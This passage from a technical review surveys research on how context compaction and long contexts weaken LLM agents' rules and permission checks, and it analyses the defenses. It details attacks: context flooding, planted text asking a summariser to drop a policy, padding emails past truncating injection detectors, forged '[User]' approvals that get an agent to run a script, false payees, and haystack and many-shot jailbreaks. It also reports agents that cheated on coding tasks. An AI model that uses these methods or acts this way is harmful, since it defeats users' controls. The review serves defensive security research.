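In the programming runs, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't be why they began. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a stronger reason to distinguish between losing a rule and breaking it.

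He took recorded histories from agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and replayed them with a policy added, varying where the policy sat and how crowded the context was. He measures crowding as a ratio, which in simplified form is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens of ordinary content competing for space}}{\text{tokens available for that content}},$$

so content begins to exceed its space above $\rho = 1$. A policy in protected system text survived at every level tested, up to $\rho = 3$. When the policy was an ordinary early message, OpenHands kept it up to $\rho = 0.75$, but at $\rho = 1$ and above, one of its methods always deleted the policy and another always weakened it. Weakening is harder to notice than deletion. "Delete the files only if the check succeeds" might become "clean up the files when appropriate", which still looks like a rule but permits what the original forbade.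 AutoGen's token-limited history kept the policy in 15 percent of cases at $\rho = 0.5$ and in none from $\rho = 0.75$.

These figures describe how the frameworks behave under pressure, but the recorded sessions naturally reached a $\rho$ of only 0.113 at most. The replay can't establish how often an agent in ordinary use reaches the pressure at which these figures apply.

Santos-Grueiro also ran 90 trials with five models to see whether they would misbehave. A tool for the prohibited action was always available, but no model proposed using it in a prohibited way. Only 20 of the trials bear directly on lost rules, because the policy was intact in the other 70. Even so, the two studies' set-ups must differ in some way, because if a missing policy led to violations at Chen's rate of 38 percent, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent trials would be $0.62^{20}$, or less than one in 10,000.

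The requests are the most likely explanation. Chen's final request is for something the rule forbids, such as an email to an outside lawyer. Santos-Grueiro's is only for neutral work, and his tool descriptions contained indirect hints of the policy in all 90 trials. Yue's inbox and Wang and colleagues' copy of it fall in between, since nobody asked for deletions but the task was to choose what to delete. Losing a rule seems to be dangerous mainly when something else in the context already points toward the forbidden action. For example, losing a rule against emailing outsiders does no harm until an outsider comes up.

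### Choosing what gets lost

An attacker might therefore want to remove one particular rule just before it would have mattered. Chen tested two ways to attempt this, both of which need only text in a document or tool result that the agent reads. In the first, the attacker floods the context with harmless-looking bulk, which triggers compaction and competes with the rule for space in the summary. In the second, the attacker adds a short passage addressed to the summariser, claiming that the policy is out of date and asking for it to be left out. Unlike flooding, this lets the attacker specify what to remove. The planted passage doesn't need to survive compaction. If the summariser omits it along with the rule, a person who inspects the context later will find only an ordinary summary.

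In their fixed form, neither attack made agents break the rule more often, on average, than plain compaction did. Agents broke it in 26 percent of episodes after flooding and 28 percent after the planted passage, compared with 30 percent after compaction alone. But Chen's benchmark always compacts the history, so it can't measure the main advantage of flooding, which is causing a compaction that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

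The averages also don't show that violation rates rose for some models and fell for another. GLM's rate rose from 0 to 22 percent with the planted passage, and Gemini's rose from 4 to 19 percent with flooding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 19 percent to 0 under both attacks. With 27 episodes per cell, 19 percent is only five violations, so it would be premature to rank the models by resistance.

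Chen then tried six strategies for the planted passage on three models, using the organisational rules. The table gives violation rates for some of the strategies.

| Planted text | DeepSeek | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk document, no request to the summariser | 85% | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed passage (the policy is out of date) | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Appeal to the summary's length limit | 95% | 60% | 65% |
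| Imitation of a system instruction | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Best strategy for each model | 100% | 85% | 65% |

The attack's success rate against Claude rose from 0 percent with the fixed passage to 65 percent with the appeal to the length limit. A developer who had tested only the fixed passage would have wrongly concluded that Claude was immune. The appeal probably works because it resembles the summariser's actual task of deciding what to cut.

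Still, the jump from 0 to 65 percent overstates what the wording added. The same bulk document with no request led Claude to break the rule in 40 percent of trials, so the best request added 25 percentage points. Choosing the best of several strategies after seeing the results also tends to overstate its effect. The search covered three models, though Chen writes that the optimised attack defeats every model.

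An attacker outside the laboratory faces a further obstacle. In Chen's threat model, the adversary makes the prohibited request once the rule is gone. Someone who can only email the user can't make that request as the user, so they would have to wait for the user to ask for something the rule forbade, or plant a second instruction and hope the agent follows it. An attacker who knows the company's routine may not have to wait long, but the success rates above apply only if the request always arrives.

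### Safety filters that read only part of the input

Overflow can also affect the software meant to catch an attack. Some harnesses pass incoming text through a safety classifier, a smaller model that flags harmful requests or planted instructions. The classifier has its own context window, usually far shorter than the agent's. *Rapid Response* (2024), a study of defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), used a classifier with a limit of 8,192 tokens and cut the middle out of anything longer, according to its appendix.

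Many current limits are lower. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists 14 configurations of prompt-injection detectors, ten of which read at most 512 tokens at a time, or about 2,000 characters. Four of the 14 split longer input into segments and use the highest score, and the other ten truncate it. If a truncating detector keeps only the beginning of an email, an attacker can open with a page of pleasantries and put the instruction after it. The detector then approves the email without checking the instruction, which the agent goes on to read.

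*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier of that name, calls this context stuffing. To counter it, the classifier reads the input in overlapping windows, for example 1,024 tokens at a time in steps of 512, and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. This covers the text that truncation would leave unread. It may work less well against an attacker who spreads a request across a long document so that every window looks harmless, because the classifier judges each window separately while the agent reads them all together.

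## Can a summary pass off an attacker's text as the user's?

Compaction can also attribute statements to the user that the user never made. A coding agent might read a web page that claims the user has already approved a command. After compaction, the agent's only record of the session may list that approval among the user's decisions. In *Compaction Laundering*, a study of open-source coding agents, Dabirsiaghi (2026) of the security company Pixee calls this laundering, because the summary makes the text appear to come from a more trustworthy source than it did.

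### How a harness loses track of who wrote what

During a session, the harness stores each message as a separate object and records its role in a separate field, which nothing inside the message can change. To prepare the history for the summariser, some harnesses join all the messages into one string and put a text label, such as "[User]", before each.

An attacker can write that label too. For example, a setup guide on the web might contain a line that begins with the user's label, followed by a claim that the user has reviewed the installation command and the agent therefore needn't ask before running it. This line is part of a tool result in the original history, but it looks exactly like something the user typed once the history is flattened into a string, because these harnesses don't escape role labels in untrusted text (alter them so they no longer work as labels).

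The summariser is prompted to record the user's constraints and preferences, so it records the approval. The harness then drops the original messages, including the tool result that showed where the approval came from, and inserts the summary into the new context as a user message.

Unit 42's attack on Amazon Bedrock also used a forged marker, but it gave the summariser instructions. The forged approval contains no instructions for the summariser. It works because the summariser is accurate, so telling it to ignore instructions in the history doesn't address the problem.

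The attacker could be a colleague who edits an onboarding document, or an outsider who puts the same line in a software package's documentation or a troubleshooting page that the agent fetches while debugging.

### Nine harnesses, two designs

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in conversations for nine coding agents and ran each agent's real summarisation prompt. Five of the agents flatten the history, while the other four pass the summariser separate messages with typed roles, which keeps the page's text marked as tool output. He ran each agent five times on each of three models. A run counted as laundering only if the summary presented the approval as the user's own, with no sign that it came from elsewhere.

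| Harness | What the summariser receives | Approval recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | One string with written labels | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | One string with written labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One string with written labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Messages with typed roles | 0 of 15 each |

With typed roles, the approval often still appeared in the summary, but as a claim from a document. The samples are small, and zero in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 percent for any one harness. But the difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

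The first experiment in the same paper gives a much lower rate for pi, 67 to 69 percent on models from three companies. This is probably because it pooled planted texts with and without the forged label, although the paper doesn't state this outright. A second analysis separates the two groups for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, and the rate is 87 percent with the label and 6 percent for the same words without it. If about three quarters of the texts had the label, the pooled rate would be roughly what the first experiment found. The nine-harness comparison used only labeled text, and its wording may explain the remaining gap between 87 and 100 percent, since it used a single approval instead of a range of texts.

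The split is also the best evidence that the label causes the laundering, because the words stayed the same. The typed-role result mostly shows that typed roles defeat this particular forgery, since a forged label has no special function in a typed history. An attacker who imitated the user's style instead of the label might still have some success, given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

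### From a recorded approval to an executed command

The false approval appeared in pi's summary in all three runs at every length tested, from about 2,800 tokens to about 908,000, which is close to the model's input limit. Its position in the conversation made no difference. In a test of five successive compactions, the planted claim was still present at the end whenever it had survived the first.

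In *Lost in Context Compaction*, by contrast, summarisers lost most of the users' real rules. The difference doesn't show that summarisers are more likely to keep forgeries than real rules, because Dabirsiaghi used stronger models and his forged approval named a command that the unfinished task needed, which made it an obvious thing to keep.

Dabirsiaghi also gave pi's summaries to a simple agent that could run commands, and checked whether it downloaded and executed the attacker's script (a harmless one, in an isolated container). For comparison, he repeated the test at two lengths with an approval that really came from the user.

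| Tokens before compaction | False approval recorded | Command run, false approval | Command run, real approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The agent became more cautious as the history grew, but no more cautious about the false approval than about the real one. In a long history, the approval is one line among many, and the agent tends to investigate before acting. With the other flattening harnesses and a session of about 300,000 tokens, the agent ran the command in one of five runs for opencode, Cline and Aider, and in four of five for OpenHands. OpenHands cuts each event to 500 characters before summarising, so its summariser received only about 63,000 tokens. When the window was actually filled, the agent ran the command in roughly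 20 to 40 percent of runs.

An attacker may be able to make this more likely. When the forged line came at the end of the session, the agent ran the command in four of five runs. When the line appeared four times, the agent never ran the command, apparently because the summariser treated the copies as boilerplate. Dash and colleagues had more success with repetition, but their documents reworded the claim each time. With only five runs per condition, these differences are only suggestive.

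Dabirsiaghi staged all of these runs, writing the conversations himself and calling the summariser directly. The agent that acted on the summary had never read the web page. It ran without approval prompts or a sandbox, which matches pi's default settings, but Codex's default sandbox would have blocked the download.

### The live test

To test the whole chain, he ran the real pi program with a scripted user. In the session he describes in detail, the user asks why some tests fail, and the agent fetches the attacker's setup guide. The agent reads the installation script, notices that it registers the computer with an outside service, and declines to run it. The user then compacts the session by hand. In the new summary, the agent's concerns appear alongside a statement that the user has approved the script. The user asks what comes next, and two seconds later the agent runs the script. In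 a matching session with the forged line removed from the guide, the agent asks for approval first.

The agent ran the script after compaction in three of six poisoned sessions and none of five clean ones. (In a sixth clean session, it ran the script before any compaction.) This is the source of the paper's "about 50 percent". It is weak evidence on its own. If the forged line had no effect and three of the 11 sessions were going to end this way regardless, the chance that all three would be poisoned ones is

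$$\binom{6}{3} \Big/ \binom{11}{3} = \frac{20}{165} \approx 12\%.$$

The results also depended heavily on the wording of the user's last message. A bare "ok" led to no executions in three poisoned sessions, while a message with some urgency led to executions in both arms. The 50 percent figure comes from a neutral question, the wording that separated the arms most clearly. The sessions were short, with one of pi's settings lowered so that compaction would have something to summarise. The paper is inconsistent about whether the false approval appeared in the summaries of all three successful attacks.

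The agent's inspection of the script was the main obstacle to the attack. In another staged test, Dabirsiaghi wrote a thorough inspection and refusal into the history. The summaries still usually recorded the false approval, but the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs. Some of those attacks also forged the agent's reasoning or a matching checksum. The summariser could compare such claims with the real tool results, and sometimes noted that they didn't match, but nothing in the flattened text can disprove a claim about what the user approved. Ye and colleagues achieved 60 percent success against leading models with forged reasoning, so a written record of real checks may be a useful defense here. However, an agent's inspections are usually less thorough than the scripted one, and compaction sometimes discarded them in the live sessions.

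All the results for executed commands come from OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise an overtly malicious conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, which would have stopped the attack at that step. A more harmful script, designed to steal login credentials, never ran in live testing, even when the summary contained the approval.

An attacker can do harm without getting a command executed. Dabirsiaghi planted a false constraint that put a folder of login code off limits, then gave a new agent the summary and a task that required editing a file in that folder. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92 percent of runs, compared with 98 percent when the user had set the constraint and 6 percent when nobody had. The same method could lead an agent that reviews code to skip a file containing a backdoor.

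### Repairs in the harness and in the prompt

The easiest fix is to escape role labels in tool results before flattening. Dabirsiaghi expects this to reduce laundering to the rate for unlabeled text, which was 6 percent with pi's prompt. He inferred this from the unlabeled runs, and the rate depends on the prompt. That rate was 28 percent when he flattened a conversation and used Gemini CLI's prompt with its protective rule removed.

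Typed roles avoid the problem, and four widely used harnesses already have them. Adding them to a harness that flattens messages into plain text requires more change, but the developer doesn't have to find every string that could pass for a label.

A rule in the summariser's prompt is less dependable. Gemini CLI tells its summariser to ignore instructions in the history. Dabirsiaghi tested that rule on flattened conversations, which Gemini CLI doesn't use. Laundering fell from 53 to 46 percent on Anthropic's model, from 83 to 62 percent on OpenAI's and from 86 to 60 percent on Zhipu's. (His discussion says the rule never brings the rate below 60 percent, but his own figure for Anthropic's model is 46.) Across the Anthropic and OpenAI models, the rule cut laundering from 28 to 3 percent for unlabeled text, but only from 79 to 69 percent for text with the forged label. Telling a model to distrust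 documents doesn't help much if the harness has labeled part of a document as the user's words.

The fourth remedy checks the summary after the model has written it. The harness still has the user's real messages, so ordinary code can compare them with each claim the summary attributes to the user. Dabirsiaghi's version tests whether a claim is more similar to the untrusted text than to anything the user said. If it is, the harness keeps the claim but marks it as unattributed. A check that required an exact match rejected 72 to 100 percent of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase.

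At the recommended setting, this check caught 77 percent of laundered claims and wrongly demoted 2 percent of legitimate ones. A stricter setting caught 82 percent and demoted 9 percent. The 324 legitimate claims came from only four sessions, so the 2 percent error rate could be quite different for other users. Dabirsiaghi wrote all the attacks before he built the check. An attacker who knew about the check could borrow the user's wording from a public issue or an email thread, and would probably get through more often. The check seems worthwhile as a second layer for a harness that already escapes its labels.

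### A permission system that reads the summary

Typed roles protect the summariser's input, but the harness also has to give the finished summary a role. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the product inserted the summary as a user message. The products' code determines this placement, so the number of recordings matters less. The compaction code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, also inserts the summary as a user message. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Codex all scored zero in Dabirsiaghi's comparison, so a harness can pass typed roles to the summariser and still present the result as the user's words.

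This matters most when software relies on the user's messages to decide what the agent may do. Fei and colleagues mainly studied Progent, which writes a policy from the user's request before any tool runs. The policy lists the tools the agent may use and limits their arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. If the user only asks how much they spent in March, the policy doesn't permit any payments, so the agent can't pay an attacker who hid a payment instruction in a bank transaction.

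Progent treats the latest user message as the request, and after compaction that message is the summary. In one case the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent wrote a new policy that allowed exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

The new policy included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking runs when the summary was in the user's position. It included the account in none of 28 runs when the identical summary arrived as a tool result, so the position alone made the difference. In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and summariser, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

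These results depend on one change to Progent. Progent's own integrations write the policy once per session, from the first request, so a later summary can't affect the policy. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, because an agent bound by the first policy completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 under fresh policies. The change is reasonable for an assistant that people use all day, but it means the experiments don't show a flaw in Progent as released.

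### The false payee

Fei and colleagues then tested a case that a permission system should handle easily. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by the attacker, lists a different account number as plain data and contains no instructions to the agent. After the session compacts, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summaries, the policy allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91 percent. When GPT-5.5 wrote it from the same summaries, the policy allowed the payment in 189 of 320 cases, or 59 percent. When either model worked from the user's own messages, its policy never allowed the payment. The conversation contained the information needed to refuse, but the summary listed the two accounts together without making clear which one the user had chosen.

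When GPT-5.4-mini read the summaries and acted under these permissive policies, it completed the payment to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and both are good at spotting planted instructions. When the notice contained an instruction, they marked the account as suspicious in all 159 summaries that kept it, and no policy based on those summaries allowed a payment to it under this request. When the notice just stated the account, they marked it as suspicious in 30 of 319 summaries. Claude Code's own model behaved similarly in live sessions. After it summarised a notice with a bare "rent account" field, four of five policies would have let the agent redirect the rent.

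Fei and colleagues wrote those policies afterwards with Progent, so the live result doesn't show that Claude Code's own safeguards would have allowed the payment. But similar automatic checks are becoming common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call instead of prompting the user, and it is now on by default in several of the company's plans.

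OpenAI has already changed Guardian, its equivalent reviewer for Codex. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has treated summaries as the assistant's words rather than the user's. Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary so that it listed a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the later version in none.

### Why better summarisers can't settle it

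A summariser can flag an instruction because honest landlords have no reason to give orders to a tenant's software. But honest landlords do send account numbers, and the digits don't show who typed them. Fei and colleagues formalise this as a theorem about any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part.

Take one record in the conversation, such as the account in a notice. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attacker did. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the chances that the system allows a payment to the stated account in each case. Then

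$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The system's only input is the text, so the probability $g(x)$ that it allows the payment given a text $x$ can't depend on who wrote $x$. This means $p_L$ and $p_A$ are averages of the same function $g$ over two distributions of texts. Because $g$ takes values between 0 and 1, these averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions.

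Suppose the distance is 0.1. A system that accepts 90 percent of genuine records must accept at least 80 percent of forged ones. If it accepts no more than 10 percent of forgeries, it can accept at most 20 percent of genuine records. A perfect imitation makes the distance zero, and the system then accepts both equally often. A better model might get closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

The theorem doesn't determine how close real forgeries come to genuine text. Fei and colleagues didn't measure that distance for actual notices, and a careless attacker may leave plenty of clues. The argument also applies before compaction, to two documents that arrive through the same tool. At that stage, however, role labels could still distinguish the user's statements from any document. Compaction makes the problem worse by putting those statements into the same undifferentiated text as the documents.

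*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long-term memory. Six open-weight models rewrote material from outside sources so that it looked like part of the user's history. Prompt filtering worked no better than no defense, and another method stopped the attacks only by rejecting legitimate actions as well. A defense that recorded each memory's source and based permissions on that record instead of the memory's wording allowed no unauthorized actions.

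### Giving the permission system the user's own words

One simple remedy is to stop presenting summaries as user messages. For example, when OpenClaw hands a conversation to a new Codex thread, it quotes earlier summaries as prior context and keeps them separate from the current request. This removes the false attribution, but a permission system that reads only the latest message then misses the user's earlier messages. In the rent example, the latest message just asks the agent to pay the rent, and none of the policies that Fei and colleagues derived from it alone restricted who could be paid.

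Under their own remedy, the witnessed-request gate, the agent still reads the summary, but the permission system reads the user's original messages.

When a user message arrives, the harness computes a tag from the message and a secret key, and attaches it to the message. Nobody without the key can forge the tag. At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order. Before the permission system writes a new policy, the gate checks the messages' tags, order and number. If every check passes, the gate releases all the user messages. Otherwise it releases none, and the agent may not call any tools.

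The tags stop an attacker from inventing a user message, and the signed order stops them from replaying an old one. Without the count, an attacker could leave out the user's latest message, which might be a cancellation.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection.

| Permission system reads | Agent reads | Policies that name the attacker | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
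|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, no compaction | Full history | 1 | 2 | 27 |

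No attacker action completed through the gate while the agent read the summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also worked without compaction. But simply moving the summary to a tool result worked equally well against these attacks, and the agent completed almost as many tasks. The rent test is better evidence for the gate, because in that test the user's earlier message rules out the attacker's account. Under the gate's policies, the agent tried to pay that account 34 times, and every attempt failed.

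The gate also withstood eight attacks designed to get around it, in 608 trials. Fei and colleagues modelled a simpler filter on OpenAI's change to Codex. It passed on the same text as the gate as long as everything stayed inside one running program, but it failed when the agent could write to the files where the harness stored its messages, because an attacker could then replay old messages or copy them in from elsewhere. If the agent cannot write to those files, the tags are unnecessary.

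The security proof assumes that the agent can't reach the keys or reset the counters, which is a serious requirement for a coding agent that runs commands on the same computer. It also assumes that the harness identifies the user's messages correctly when they arrive. The gate treats anything the user pastes as the user's own words, including the attacker's notice if the user copies it into the chat. The same presumably applies to text that a link fills in, as with the promotional buttons Microsoft found.

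Verification took only 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request, and each message needs only a 32-byte tag. But the permission system also has to read every message the user has sent in the session, and if the user pastes in long documents, those messages could eventually exceed the system's own context window. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions and haven't yet built it into a commercial product.

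The gate can also block payments that the user wants. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the user's messages don't contain an account number. Policies based on those messages allowed the notice's account in no sessions with GPT-4o and in 10 percent of sessions with GPT-5.5. The policy writer never saw the notice, so an honest landlord's account would presumably have been blocked as often. Fei and colleagues suggest that tools could sign their output so that the permission system can verify a document's source. Until the landlord's bank or letting agent provides such signatures, the user will have to confirm the account number.

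## Would a larger context window remove the risk?

A larger window lets a harness keep more of the history, so it deletes and summarises less. In the earlier example, a harness with an 8,000-token window deleted the user's opening rule at the tenth turn. With a window of one million tokens and the same reserves, the rule survives as long as

$$50 + 700n \le 998{,}500,$$

or for 1,426 turns. An attacker who wanted to push the rule out after three turns would need a tool result of about four million characters, up from 17,400. Few sessions get that long, and if the harness never compacts, no summary can omit the rule or credit the user with an attacker's words.

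Even a one-million-token window can fill up. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes tests without compaction in which Claude Opus 4.8 reached that limit in 153 of 200 runs, because it reasoned at much greater length than the other models. Claude Opus 5 reached it in only 6 of 500. Many harnesses also compact long before the window is full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives as one reason that a model's reasoning gets worse as its context grows, so the length it can use well is often much shorter than its limit. Chen cites practitioners who compact at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. If a harness uses a fixed threshold like that, a larger window doesn't make the user's rule any safer.

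A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. In Salle and colleagues' runs, for example, the programming agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

### Rules that stay in view

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well models follow "do" and "do not" rules as a conversation grows. In the test, an agent investigates a fictional server fault. At the second turn it reads a policy file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three require something, such as an incident number, and five forbid something, such as bullet points. After a set number of turns, from 5 to 25, the user asks for a detailed report, and a program checks it against all eight rules. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, and the contexts peaked at about 35,000 tokens.

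Results for individual rules are available for four of the models. The table gives the share of reports that kept a rule when the agent had only its three basic tools.

| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
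| Qwen 3.5 397B | No bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | End with a set tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The abstract reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 to 33 percent while compliance with requirements held at 100 percent. Those figures compare one prohibition with one requirement in one model. All four models followed the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87 percent of reports, and Qwen usually omitted the required closing tag. Gemma broke a rule in only 2 of its 363 trials. The data therefore support the narrower claim that some models gradually stop following a prohibition when it goes against a strong habit, such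 as using bullet points in a technical report.

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, meaning that the policy competes with more and more text for the model's attention. But a model also tends to copy its own earlier replies, so replies that include the incident number make it more likely to keep following that rule, while replies with bullet points make it more likely to keep breaking the rule against them. Gamage acknowledges that the study's design can't separate this effect from dilution.

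Another part of the experiment suggests that the content of the extra text matters more than its length. Adding 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, made several models break rules more often. For two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage replaced the cloud-computing definitions with slightly longer definitions of monitoring tools. The monitoring definitions caused 38 percent as many extra failures as the cloud-computing ones in Gemini, and no extra failures in Llama.

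The paper presents its rules as the kind an operator puts in the system prompt, but the agent read them from a file, as a tool result. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested an actual system prompt on small open models. They inserted passages from old books between a safety instruction and a jailbreak attempt. The instruction helped less as the passages grew longer, and eventually the model resisted less often with the instruction than without it, given the same padding. An add-on trained to produce the safe behavior kept working at every length. Protecting system text from deletion therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays effective, at least in models of this size.

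Gamage proposes repeating the prohibitions before the turn at which compliance drops to 50 percent, which is about turn 11 for Mistral and turn 7 for Qwen. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it in the paper. The threshold is also too lenient for a security rule, since Mistral was already breaking the ban on bullet points in almost half the trials at turn 10.

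### Remembering a rule without following it

Asking an agent what its rules are may not reveal this problem, because a model can restate an instruction it fails to follow. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven recent models a lasting instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation with requests that made it awkward to follow. At a chosen turn they copied the conversation, then asked the model to restate the instruction in one copy and gave it the next task in the other. In 88.6 percent of the failures they observed, the model could still restate the instruction. Similarly, in *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models restated a creative brief with 97.3 percent accuracy but still departed from it over several turns of work.

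The same experiment gives little evidence that models generally follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer. Zhu and Yuan count an answer as a success only if it follows the instruction and completes the task. Average success was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4 percent and fell 10 points between those turns. These conversations were too short to show what happens after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

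### Refusals in a long context

A model's refusal to help with, say, fraud comes mainly from training, so a harness can't delete it, but a long context can still weaken it. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack from 2024, filled the prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. According to *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), the attack's success grew with the number of examples, following a power law, but developers have since hardened leading models against plain examples of this kind.

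In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the added text needn't be harmful. They put a harmful request at the start of the prompt and followed it with up to about 20,000 tokens of harmless, textbook-like passages on the same subject. The table gives the share of 80 requests that each model carried out.

| Model | Request alone | With harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
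|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also became worse at the tasks, so fewer of its answers were useful to an attacker. Irrelevant web code had much less effect on Llama than passages on the subject. The attack worked best with the request at the start of the context and much less well with it at the end. An agent that receives a task and then reads documents about it for an hour also has the request at the start. However, all four models are small or old, and Gemini's rise of 6 points is modest.

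In agents, a longer context can raise or lower the refusal rate. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks that require several tool calls, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent, although it was lower again at 800,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent by 200,000 tokens according to the abstract, or by half according to the main text. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then more often as it approached its limit.

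By 200,000 tokens, Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the fall in its refusals didn't make it more useful to a criminal. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its performance on harmless tasks halved, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of these refusals. Some agents refused only after making a tool call, when they may already have gathered information or changed something.

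Newer models mostly respond safely to explicit harmful requests, even in long contexts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests and found that splitting a request reduced safe responses much more than lengthening the context did. When the context contained the whole request, the average share of safe responses was 100 percent without added text and 95 percent at 64,000 tokens, though Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 percent. When the model had to piece the request together from two fragments, the average was 60 percent without added text and 45 percent at 64,000 tokens.

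An agent that refuses at first may also give in later. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, measures how often this happens under continued pressure. The rate was at most 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 percent for Mistral Large 3.

### Why one model kept every visible rule

Chen found that GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a 5,900-token history, while Gamage measured a decline. Chen's shorter history can't fully explain the difference. In the bullet-point test without the added tools, Mistral already broke the rule in 27 percent of trials at turn 5, when contexts averaged only 2,639 tokens.

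The rules also differ in how many chances they give the model to fail. In Chen's test the agent makes one tool call, and the request directly involves whatever the rule restricts, such as an email to an outsider. That probably works as a reminder. A long report gives the model a chance to use a bullet point on every line, and nothing in the request brings up the rule. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each decision. This is compatible with Chen's larger run, whose 95 percent interval for violations of a visible rule extends to 1.4 percent. In a report of 40 lines, the chance of at least one slip would be

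$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%.$$

Lines in a report aren't really independent, because a model that starts a bulleted list usually continues it. But the example shows how a model could appear perfect in one test and unreliable in the other. The models also differ. GLM-5.1 wasn't in the bullet-point study, and Gemma, which was, hardly ever failed.

Chen's control therefore tells us little about a context a hundred times longer.

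### Closer to a million tokens

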